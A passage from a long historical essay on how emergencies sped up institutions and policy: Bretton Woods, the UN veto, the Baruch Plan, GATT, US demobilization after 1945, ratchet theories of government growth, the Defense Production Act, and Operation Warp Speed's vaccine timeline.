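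The negotiators also agreed on wording that each side could interpret differently. A member could change its exchange rate to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the agreement never defined. The joint statement said that a member "shall be entitled" to buy currency from the IMF for payments "consistent with the purposes of the Fund". The British took this to mean nearly automatic access, while the Americans wanted the IMF to be able to refuse. Countries could keep their wartime currency restrictions for a transitional period with no firm end, but after five years they would have to consult the IMF about any that remained.

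Another dispute, over Britain's wartime debts, never reached the agreement. India and Egypt had built up huge claims on Britain by supplying it during the war, and they wanted the conference to help them collect. Keynes promised that Britain would repay everything, and the conference moved on. The debt strained Britain's finances for years.

### How the great powers got their veto

The UN's founders had to settle their hardest question, how the Security Council would vote, because the Council was responsible for peace and could not decide anything without a voting rule. The League of Nations had required the agreement of every member present for almost every decision, which made it very difficult to act against an aggressor. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, traces how the founders replaced this requirement with a veto for a few great powers.

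A small State Department staff under Leo Pasvolsky was already drafting papers on a world organization in the summer of 1943. By the end of that year, the American plan included the option of requiring all the great powers to agree before the organization's council could use force. The leaders of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China all wanted a veto in most cases, but they disagreed about whether a great power could use its veto in a dispute it was party to. The Soviet Union insisted on that right because it expected to have few supporters on the council.

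Diplomats from the four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, for nearly seven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 1944. They agreed on most of the organization's structure but left the voting rule open. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled it at Yalta in February 1945. A great power involved in a dispute would have to abstain from council votes on settling it peacefully, but it could veto the use of force, even against itself.

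Fifty governments took part in the San Francisco conference, where the smaller states attacked the veto. Herbert Evatt of Australia accepted that countries providing the troops should be able to block military action, but objected to letting them block discussion. In early June the Soviet delegation announced that a great power could block discussion. Harry Hopkins, an American envoy who was already in Moscow to discuss Poland, raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called it insignificant and dropped the demand. Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, believed that the conference would have failed if Stalin had refused.

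The great powers then refused to bargain further. Senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of the delegates to show what defeating the veto would mean. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. James argues that much about the veto could have turned out differently, including how many countries held it, but that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

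Those few countries still did much of the bargaining among themselves during the conference. The US State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor* counts 41 meetings of the four or five leading powers in San Francisco. The committees could not start substantive work until 7 May because they were waiting for those powers to agree on joint amendments.

The veto also won over the Senate, which approved the charter by 89 votes to 2 a month after the signing. Roosevelt had put leading Republicans in the delegation, which Wilson had failed to do in 1919. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died two weeks before the conference, later wrote that no arrangement without the veto would have passed.

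Timing probably helped too. The planners chose to meet before the war ended because they feared that governments would turn to their own rebuilding once peace came. Several foreign ministers and other senior diplomats did leave early after Germany surrendered in May. An emergency can therefore speed up agreement partly because negotiators expect governments to be less willing to agree once it passes.

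### The Baruch Plan

The plan to put atomic energy under international control was also drafted quickly, soon after the Manhattan Project had produced the bomb. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a UN atomic energy commission. An American committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency, began work in January 1946 and had a detailed plan by March. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations under its supervision.

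Bernard Baruch, the financier who had led the wartime rubber committee, presented a harsher version to the UN commission in June. Under it, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively defeated it.

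The United States would not destroy its bombs before it knew what the Soviet Union was building, and the Soviet Union would not open its territory to inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. A compromise would have needed inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington without alarming Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that any such arrangement was possible. They conclude that clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

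Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but the evidence fits their conclusion. The American committee designed a far more intrusive institution than the UN in about two months, so slow drafting can hardly have been the obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI, and warn that nuclear programs are probably easier to verify than AI development, which is spread across private companies. That difference matters for scenarios such as *AI 2040*, which imagines an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

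### The trade organization that never opened

The planners also wanted an International Trade Organization (ITO) to reduce tariffs and other trade barriers. British and American experts made a promising start in the autumn of 1943, but protectionists in both countries objected within weeks, and the talks largely stopped until December 1944. Governments agreed on a charter in Havana in March 1948.

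By then, negotiators had allowed so many exceptions to win support that, in Pressnell's account, Congress found the charter unacceptable. In April 1949 Truman asked Congress to approve membership, but it never voted. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, attributes the failure chiefly to opposition within the United States, which led the administration to give up by the end of 1950. Concessions had helped the UN Charter through the Senate because they protected American freedom of action, but many of the exceptions in the Havana charter protected other countries' trade restrictions, which gave American exporters little reason to support it.

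A more modest agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), survived. In October 1947, while the ITO was still under negotiation, 23 governments concluded GATT as a temporary measure. Truman could bring the United States in under powers Congress had already given him to negotiate tariffs. GATT was binding only where it did not conflict with a country's existing laws, according to the economic history article *From GATT to WTO*, and it was not a formal organization. Yet it governed much of world trade until 1994. It started quickly because governments had to change little to join, and they then used it to cut tariffs over several decades.

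### From signed charters to working rules

Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members were to sign agreements stating which troops, ships and aircraft they would provide to the Security Council. A committee of the great powers' military chiefs produced a report in 1947, but they had agreed on only part of it, and the council could not resolve the rest. No country ever signed such an agreement, according to Harvard Law School's *Arts 43–47 Primer* (2024). When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the council could call on members to help defend South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the meetings. He returned in August and resumed using the veto.

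Atomic inspection eventually came in a much weaker form. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, after a conference of about five weeks, and the agency came into being in July 1957. It owned no mines and could not stop anyone from building a bomb. At first, its inspectors mainly checked projects that the agency had assisted or that governments chose to place under its supervision. Most countries without nuclear weapons began to accept inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 24 years after Baruch's speech. The five countries that already had the bomb were exempt.

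Britain tried to meet one of the IMF's currency rules early and failed. The rule required countries to make their currencies convertible, meaning that foreigners who earned them through trade could freely exchange them for others. Bretton Woods had given countries at least five years to do this, but the United States made Britain promise to do it within one year in return for a loan of $3.75 billion. Britain made the pound convertible in July 1947. Holders of pounds rushed to exchange them for dollars, and the government had to suspend convertibility in less than six weeks because the British economy had not recovered enough from the war to sustain it.

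The vague wording on borrowing also caused trouble. In May 1947 the IMF's board, echoing earlier American reservations, claimed the right to challenge or refuse a member's request to borrow. The next year it told countries receiving Marshall Aid, the American program for rebuilding Europe, to ask for dollars only in exceptional cases. Lending fell from $606 million in the IMF's first fourteen months to $28 million in the year to April 1951. It recovered strongly only when the Suez crisis of 1956 threatened the pound.

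Meanwhile, European governments made more progress through a smaller group. The European Payments Union, founded in 1950, settled debts among its members and gave them limited automatic credit, much as Keynes had proposed for the whole world. Members had to follow a code for removing limits on imports from one another. The share of private trade free of such limits rose from 65 percent in June 1951 to 89 percent in January 1959, though these figures were mostly based on the 1948 pattern of trade and did not include the effect of tariffs. The United States helped by tolerating continued restrictions on its exports.

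The main Western European currencies became convertible at the end of 1958, and their governments formally accepted the IMF's central rule on convertibility in 1961. The IMF had opened five and a half years after Keynes's draft, but more than nineteen years passed between the draft and those countries' acceptance of the rule. The war helped bring governments to Bretton Woods, but they could keep the promises they made there only once their economies had recovered and they had enough dollars to pay for imports.

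## Demobilization after 1945 and the powers that stayed

The United States dismantled most of its war economy in under two years. At the war's peak, about 45 percent of the American labor force was serving in the military or making war goods, according to *Postlude to War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war effort. By the middle of 1947 the armed forces had shrunk by seven-eighths, and unemployment was still below 4 percent. Western European governments, by comparison, did not accept the currency rules they had signed at Bretton Woods until 1961.

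| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel in June | 12 million | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| Defense spending, share of GDP (fiscal year ending in June) | 37% | 19% | 5.5% |
| Unemployment, average for the year | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Rise in consumer prices, December to December | 2% | 18% | 9% |

Many economists had expected another depression. In 1943 Paul Samuelson warned that if the government demobilized hastily, dropped price controls and slashed its deficits, the country would face the worst unemployment in any economy's history. The government then did all three within about eighteen months. In August 1945 the federal reconversion office predicted that as many as eight million people might be out of work by the following spring, but the number stayed below three million. Other forecasters correctly worried more about inflation, because they remembered that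 prices had risen faster after the First World War than during it.

### Canceling contracts and clearing factories

When a war order ended, the manufacturer's money was tied up in raw materials and half-finished parts, and government-owned machines often crowded its factory floor. The company could not go back to making goods such as refrigerators until the government had paid what it owed and cleared the floor.

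Officials began working on how to settle cancelled war contracts after a cut in orders at International Harvester in April 1943 drew attention to the problem. In February 1944 Bernard Baruch and John Hancock recommended quick settlements, and Congress put most of their advice into the Contract Settlement Act that July. A contractor filed a claim and could draw partial payments or a government-backed loan while waiting. Trained teams then negotiated the final sum directly with the firm. The Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, could review a settlement only afterwards and only for fraud. The government also had to remove its property within 60 days of receiving an inventory.

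Under these rules, firms no longer had to wait for a full audit. The government risked overpaying some firms so that all of them could restart sooner. In August 1945 alone, the War Department canceled 70,848 contracts. By the end of the year, agencies had settled all but 52,000 of the 303,000 contracts canceled during and after the war, though those left included many of the hardest and accounted for more than half of the $64 billion in claims. Fewer than 6 percent of requests to clear a plant took longer than 60 days.

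Selling surplus property went badly by comparison. Congress required sellers to give federal agencies first choice, then state and local governments and nonprofit institutions, then veterans, farmers and small businesses. It also put a three-member board in charge, and the members' disagreements delayed sales until Congress replaced the board with a single administrator. By the end of 1945 the government had sold $2.9 billion of the $12.9 billion in property it had to sell, and it expected another $33 billion worth in 1946. Some of the backlog was unavoidable, since about a third of the unsold stock was aircraft that nobody would buy. But each group of buyers also wanted first choice of the surplus, whereas almost everyone had agreed that contractors should be paid quickly.

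Attempts to restart civilian production during the war achieved little. In June 1944 Donald Nelson of the War Production Board proposed letting factories make civilian goods where workers and materials were available. The military objected that this would draw labor away from weapons production, Roosevelt sent Nelson on a mission to China, and the German counterattack that winter nearly stopped the plan. *Postlude to War* concludes that very few extra goods reached consumers before Japan surrendered, although the preparations sped up reconversion afterwards.

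Officials lifted controls much faster than they had imposed them. On 16 August 1945, the day after the announcement of Japan's surrender, they dropped all manpower controls and stopped rationing gasoline and canned food. By the end of the month the War Production Board had scrapped the Controlled Materials Plan and several hundred other orders. At the end of the year only sugar still required ration stamps.

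### Why the depression did not come

In the month after the surrender, more than 2.5 million workers lost war jobs, and from September to December the Army discharged an average of 1.2 million soldiers a month, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered*. But fewer people looked for work than pessimists had expected, because many women, teenagers and older people left the labor force, some unwillingly, and many veterans went to school.

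The GI Bill, which Roosevelt signed in June 1944, paid a veteran's tuition, up to $500 a year, along with a living allowance. It also guaranteed part of a loan for a house, farm or business, and paid unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to a year. About 2.2 million veterans went to college under the program, and several million more trained for a trade. At the peak in 1947 nearly half of all college students were veterans, so the program kept a million or more people out of the job market when forecasters had expected unemployment to be worst. Local officials and banks controlled much of the money, and they shut out many Black veterans. Congress did less for civilians, rejecting every proposal to improve unemployment insurance for laid-off war workers.

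Households also started spending. They had saved roughly a quarter of their disposable income in 1944, when there were few cars or appliances to buy, and the usual explanation of the boom is that they spent these savings after the war. Robert Higgs, an economic historian, objects that they mostly kept the savings and paid for new goods by saving less of their current income. The savings could still have encouraged spending, because people with money in the bank can more comfortably spend their whole paycheck. Higgs attributes the boom to a recovery in business confidence as the more radical New Dealers lost influence and investors stopped fearing for their property. This is harder to test, because a huge backlog of orders would have given firms a reason to invest anyway.

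Manufacturers could switch back to civilian production quickly because they already knew how to make what people wanted. Ford's most popular car of 1946 was almost identical to its 1942 model except for a new steel grille, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Car production resumed in July 1945 but did not reach full speed until 1946, and industry as a whole had nearly finished reconverting by that December.

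Official statistics show real GDP falling by more than a tenth in 1946, as in a severe depression, even though jobs were plentiful. Higgs attributes this mismatch to flaws in the wartime figures. Wartime GDP, like Field's productivity estimates, depends on prices that no market set, such as the price of a tank. Wartime unemployment was low largely because 12 million people were in the military. Real wartime consumption was also lower than it appeared, since the price index did not account for shortages and shoddy goods.

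Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, applies the same reasoning to factories and equipment. From 1942 to 1945 net private investment was minus $6.2 billion, because private capital wore out faster than firms replaced it. Net government investment was $99.4 billion, but Higgs finds that most of it had little or no value beyond helping to win the war. This finding is a good reason not to call 1944 a year of prosperity, but the build-up was still fast, because the planes and ships existed whatever they were worth. The finding also makes reconversion look more impressive, since the fall in GDP hides rapid growth in civilian production.

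### Protests, strikes and prices

The Army released soldiers by a points system that gave credit for length of service, time overseas, combat and children. A soldier needed 85 points at first and 50 by the end of 1945. Many soldiers still found the pace too slow. Some called themselves the "Ohio boys", for "Over the Hill in October", and threatened to vote Republican if they were not home by Christmas, according to the textbook chapter *Post-War Prosperity and Cold War Fears, 1945-1960*. In October 1945 the secretaries of war and the Navy warned President Truman that rapid demobilization was weakening the country's position abroad. He agreed but felt powerless to stop it. When the Army slowed discharges in January 1946, thousands of soldiers demonstrated in Manila, Paris and Frankfurt.

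*Postlude to War* concludes that only a shortage of transport limited how fast troops came home. The military had planned to keep a substantial trained force but had to abandon this plan. Demobilization was fast partly because the government had lost control of it.

The unions' wartime promise not to strike ended with the war. Workers wanted higher wages to make up for lost overtime pay, while employers wanted higher prices before they would agree. The National War Labor Board had settled such disputes during the war, but it had planned only to shut down. About 4.6 million workers went on strike in 1946, more than in any other year in American history.

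Price controls lapsed at the end of June 1946, after Truman vetoed a renewal he considered too weak. Consumer prices rose by almost 6 percent in July. Congress then restored the controls in a weaker form, but ranchers held back cattle until Truman freed meat prices in October. He dropped most of the remaining controls in November. Part of the measured inflation had probably happened during the war, when the index missed black-market prices.

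Housing took longest to recover. The government lifted its limits on construction in October 1945, and builders began using scarce lumber and pipe for shops and offices while veterans crowded in with relatives. Five months later officials brought the limits back. Builders started about a million homes in 1946, three times as many as the year before, but after fifteen years of depression and war the country needed several million.

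### Two versions of the ratchet

The ratchet effect is the claim that government grows in a crisis and does not shrink fully back afterwards. In 1961, the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed a tax-based version called the displacement effect. In normal times, they argued, voters have a fairly fixed idea of how much tax is tolerable, which holds spending down even when officials want to spend more. A war persuades people to accept much higher taxes. When it ends, military spending falls, but people have grown used to the higher taxes, so the government can spend some of the extra revenue on civilian programs.

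American budgets after 1945 fit this pattern poorly at first. Federal spending was just under 10 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940, more than 40 percent in 1944 and between 11 and 12 percent in 1948. Interest on the war debt and veterans' benefits more than account for the increase between 1940 and 1948, so there is no sign that new civilian programs contributed to it. The large permanent increase came with the Korean War, when defense spending rose to about 14 percent of GDP, and defense spending did not fall below 7 percent until the early 1970s.

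Higgs developed a different theory in the 1980s. He cares less about how much a government spends than about how much of economic life it can control. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages becomes larger, but one that drafts them has acquired a new kind of power. In his account, the process runs as follows:

1. A crisis begins, and people demand quick action and tolerate less debate, so officials have more freedom to do what they think best.
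2. The measures are expensive, and support would fall if people saw the full price. Officials therefore prefer commands to taxes. If a volunteer would want $3,000 a year and the Army pays a draftee $1,000, the other $2,000 is a cost to the draftee that never appears in the budget.
3. When the crisis passes, the government gives up many of its new powers, but some agencies, laws and court rulings survive.
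4. People have now seen the government do these things, and many have come to regard them as normal. The next crisis starts from there.

Higgs compares the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached without one. An index of government size that starts at 100 and normally grows 3 percent a year would reach 134 after ten years. If a crisis drives it to 300 and it falls back to 150 by the tenth year, the ratchet accounts for 16 points of the 50-point increase, and the other 34 would have come without the crisis.

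Tax withholding is the clearest American example of a wartime measure that stayed. The United States also never cut its military back to its tiny prewar size. The armed forces were more than four times as large in 1947 as in 1939, and the National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council. Conscription lapsed in March 1947, but Congress revived it fifteen months later and kept it until 1973. It is uncertain how much of this came from the Second World War, because the conflict with the Soviet Union gave the government a new reason for all of it. Rationing and production orders to factories vanished almost completely. They were a daily nuisance to consumers and manufacturers, and enforcing them required a large staff.

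### Testing for a ratchet

The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined American federal spending from 1800 onwards. The Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression each initially appeared to have left spending permanently higher. He then allowed for the wars' lasting costs and for the tendency of each year's spending to resemble the previous year's, which can make a temporary jump look permanent. After these adjustments, only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression remained clear. Both occurred close to the time when government growth generally accelerated, early in the twentieth century, so Holcombe thinks the real puzzle is why the trend changed. Federal spending rose from 2.5 percent of national output in 1913 to 22.5 percent in 1990, according to his paper *The Growth of the Federal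 Government in the 1920s*.

Econlib, an online economics reference, similarly objects that Peacock and Wiseman's theory cannot explain why American government spending was so stable for so long before 1929, despite several wars, or why it grew so steadily later. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2011) tested the ratchet theory and the rival theory that government grows because countries get richer, using about two centuries of data from Sweden and Britain. Its title suggests that neither theory holds as a general law. The First World War offers better support for the ratchet theory, since civilian programs took a permanently larger share of public spending or national income in several of the countries that fought it.

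Higgs's defenders answer that these tests measure the wrong thing. The Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* argues that economists overlook the scope and power of government because there is no convenient data series for them. This is a fair reply to a test based on spending, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a historian can nearly always find some power that survived. A better test is to follow particular emergency laws and count what lapsed as well as what stayed.

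### The Defense Production Act and the end of COVID-19 measures

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It let four of the act's seven parts expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those parts had allowed the president to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and property loans. The surviving parts let the government put its orders ahead of those from a firm's other customers and pay companies to expand production, along with some general provisions to support these powers.

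Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the second lapse, agencies could not sign new contracts with priority status, though Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* notes that they could arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones. A stopgap law of September 2026 extended the act only until 11 December 2026, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* explains. A separate bill would renew it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

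The permitted uses of the Defense Production Act grew even as its powers shrank. Congress has broadened the act's definition of national defense over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Presidents of both parties used the act against COVID-19, and President Biden also used it for clean energy. According to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026), President Trump invoked it in June 2026 to replace weapons used in the war with Iran, a use close to the act's original purpose. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that his administration has also drawn on a $1 billion fund under the act to offer up to $425 million for upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline that New York officials oppose. Grabow (2026),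 in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that a wartime law has become a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

The act's expiry date has forced Congress to vote on it repeatedly but has not ended it. Congress dropped the powers that restricted nearly everybody and kept those that help the government buy things and support particular firms, so this history fits neither a simple ratchet, in which powers never shrink, nor a full return to earlier limits. The powers that Congress kept have grateful recipients and few organized opponents.

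Most American COVID-19 measures ended too, though more slowly than wartime rationing. The national emergency lasted until April 2023 and the public health emergency until May 2023, more than three years after they began. Courts ended some measures earlier, including a national eviction ban that the Supreme Court struck down in August 2021. A larger tax credit for parents expired after 2021, even though tens of millions of families received it. Other measures outlasted the emergencies. Congress has repeatedly extended Medicare's wider coverage of phone and video appointments, and in late 2024 the health department extended legal protection for makers of COVID-19 vaccines and tests through 2029.

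### What made the changes reversible

American factories and shoppers could return to their old ways quickly because the country could still produce what they were used to. Detroit's carmakers, for example, still had their 1942 designs, and bombing had not damaged their plants. A government can cancel an order in a day, but shortages take longer to end. Britain came out of the war short of food, fuel and dollars. It began rationing bread in 1946, which it had avoided during the war, and did not end food rationing until 1954.

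The dismantled controls were also easy to rebuild. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act in less than three months. Price controls returned in January 1951, and a new Controlled Materials Plan followed that July. The original plan had taken nearly four years to introduce, but this time officials could copy one that many of them had helped run.

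## Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's program to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services ran it together, partly using Defense Production Act powers that Congress had kept since the Korean War. In December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence, the FDA first authorized a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use, before full approval. Vaccines had traditionally taken more than ten years to reach approval, according to the review article *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, and the previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine of the 1960s.

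| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 15 May | Government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final trials | 198 |
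| 9 November | Pfizer announces its first efficacy results | 303 |
| 20 November | Pfizer requests authorization | 314 |
| 11 December | FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
| 18 December | FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

Moderna, an American biotechnology company, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) designed a vaccine in two days, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. About four-fifths of the eleven months came after the first volunteer was injected. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* gives a total of 326 days, which matches Britain's authorization of the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the American authorization.

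### Research done before the pandemic

Many older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, which manufacturers have to grow. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make one viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognize. To target a new virus, a company changes the instructions and keeps most of the product and the manufacturing process. Researchers call this kind of reusable design a platform.

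Making the mRNA platform work had taken decades. Injected mRNA caused inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that altering one of its chemical building blocks could prevent much of the reaction. Other scientists developed tiny droplets of fat to carry the fragile molecule into cells. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its platform, according to the Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Moderna was testing mRNA vaccines in people by 2016.

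Scientists also knew which protein a vaccine should copy. Coronaviruses use a protein called the spike to enter cells, and the spike changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike's original shape. While studying MERS, a related coronavirus that appeared in 2012, researchers at the NIH and several universities found that changing two of the spike's amino acids locked it in that shape. Moderna and Pfizer used this change in their vaccines in 2020.

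The vaccines came fifteen years after Karikó and Weissman's discovery, fairly close to the usual twenty between a discovery and the technology that uses it. The eleven months therefore show how fast companies could adapt, test and produce something they already largely knew how to make, as American shipyards did with a British freighter design. Urgency and money may not be enough where that knowledge is missing, as with HIV, for which scientists have been seeking a vaccine since the 1980s.

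### How the companies and the government saved time

Vaccines normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than a hundred volunteers, phase 2 tests for an immune response in up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests in thousands whether the vaccine prevents disease. Each phase costs more than the one before, so companies usually study the results of one before paying for the next.

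In 2020 the companies overlapped the phases of their trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that one company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the six months it would normally have taken. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. At least half of the companies began human trials without completing certain animal studies, relying on results from other vaccines made on the same platform or running the studies alongside the trials. One company also skipped the search for the smallest effective dose and accepted that it might give people more vaccine than they needed. Smaller doses may have let the supply reach more people when vaccine was scarce a few months later.

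Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Making 100 million doses in advance at $12.25 each risks $1.2 billion, and if the vaccine has an even chance of failing, the average loss is about $610 million. Few companies would take that risk to start selling a few months earlier. The risk was worth taking for the country because COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

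The government took on this risk in different ways. In April 2020 HHS gave Moderna $430 million for clinical trials and other development work. In August the Department of Defense ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January. It paid Moderna in stages, before anyone knew whether the FDA would authorize the vaccine. Pfizer, which was working with the German company BioNTech, took no U.S. government money for development. Under its July contract, the government would pay $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only after authorization and as the doses arrived. This independence meant that officials got less information from Pfizer. The other five companies in the program let officials into their factories to watch production, but Pfizer did not.

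Pfizer signed its first US government contract for the vaccine only days before its phase 3 trial began, so American funding can explain little of its earlier progress. Its partner BioNTech received development money from the German government. The sale guaranteed by the American contract probably mattered more for manufacturing than for development. Moderna, which had never sold a product, depended much more on public money.

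Like the Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed funded several approaches at once. It backed six vaccines, two on each of three platforms: mRNA, a harmless virus that carries the gene for the spike protein, and purified spike protein. Only the protein platform had already produced a licensed vaccine in the United States, so a program that backed only the proven method would have chosen the slowest of the three. The FDA authorized Novavax's protein vaccine in July 2022, nineteen months after Pfizer's, and never authorized the one from Sanofi and GSK.

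Vaccine makers faced worldwide competition for supplies. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually been ready to ship within a week. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act to give priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. They also sped up visas for foreign technicians who could install equipment, asked the military to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants, and had the Army Corps of Engineers oversee factory expansions.

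The FDA shortened its review by looking at data as they arrived. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), it asked companies to send detailed manufacturing information at least a month before requesting authorization. The agency then took 21 days to decide on Pfizer's request, while its standard review of a full license application takes about ten months.

By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to the vaccines, up from about $13 billion at the end of 2020. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* gives a total of $29.2 billion for purchase orders, presumably because it includes later orders. The $20 billion was about 0.1 percent of a year's GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

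### Waiting for infections and side effects

The phase 3 trials randomly gave half of the volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waited to see who fell ill.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Interval between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| Researchers counted cases from | 7 days after second dose | 14 days after second dose |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
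| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |

Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine lowers the rate of disease:

efficacy = 1 − (rate in the vaccine group ÷ rate in the placebo group)

In Pfizer's trial the rates were 3.6 and 72.9 cases per thousand person-years, so efficacy was 1 − 3.6/72.9, or 95 percent.

Pfizer's placebo group of about 17,500 people had roughly 25 cases a week. If the disease had been half as common, collecting the same number of cases would have taken about twice as long, so the wave of infections in autumn 2020 sped up the trials. Paying for more volunteers could also shorten the wait, because twice as many volunteers would produce twice as many cases a week, but money could not shorten the interval between doses. Researchers could not count a case until 28 days after a volunteer's first injection in Pfizer's trial, or 42 days in Moderna's.

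Regulators added a wait for side effects. In October 2020 the FDA said it would expect a median of two months of follow-up, meaning that at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had to be at least two months past their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), two FDA vaccine officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that side effects plausibly caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and doctors need some time to notice and assess them. Two months of follow-up would also show whether protection faded almost immediately. A full license usually requires at least six months of safety data, so the FDA had already cut this wait by about two-thirds.

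Pfizer requested authorization on 20 November. For half of its volunteers to have two months of follow-up by then, they must have had their second dose by about 20 September and their first, three weeks earlier, by the end of August. The trial began on 27 July, so the time from its start to the request consisted of about five weeks of recruitment, three weeks between doses and two months of follow-up.

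### Too few doses, then slow injections

Sources differ on the program's production goal. GAO describes it as 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, while *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* says all 300 million were due by January. The first doses came in time, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January. They had released 226 million by 29 March.

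The program had planned vaccine manufacturing much more carefully than vaccination, which states, hospitals and pharmacies carried out. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December. By then the government had distributed more than 12 million doses, but health workers had given fewer than 3 million injections. State officials often didn't know how many doses they would receive or when, and Congress approved most of the money for giving the injections only in late December. In September GAO had told HHS to set a date for sharing a national distribution plan.

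The clinics caught up within a few months. By 27 March they had used 82 percent of the doses delivered, and in mid-April they were giving more than 3 million a day. After that, the main limit was how many people wanted the vaccine.

The worst manufacturing failure happened in Baltimore, where the contractor Emergent BioSolutions was making ingredients for both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. In March 2021 the companies found that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, and they threw away enough for up to 15 million doses. The FDA found dirty conditions and poorly trained staff, and production stopped for more than three months. By the end of May 2021, Johnson & Johnson had delivered only about a quarter of the 87 million doses GAO had expected. Congressional investigators later found that Emergent's problems had ruined nearly 400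 million doses' worth of vaccine.

Two of the program's six vaccines depended on the same plant, so one accident disrupted both. Backing several vaccines limited the damage, because Pfizer and Moderna delivered enough doses for every adult who wanted to be vaccinated.

### Could the vaccines have come sooner?

In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* that phase 3 be replaced with human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for chance infections. The volunteers could become seriously ill or die, but an earlier vaccine might save many more lives. *Pandemic clinical trials* estimates that such a trial could in theory measure efficacy within weeks, with only 100 to 200 volunteers. According to the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*,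 one study found that challenge trials would have produced a licensed vaccine one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

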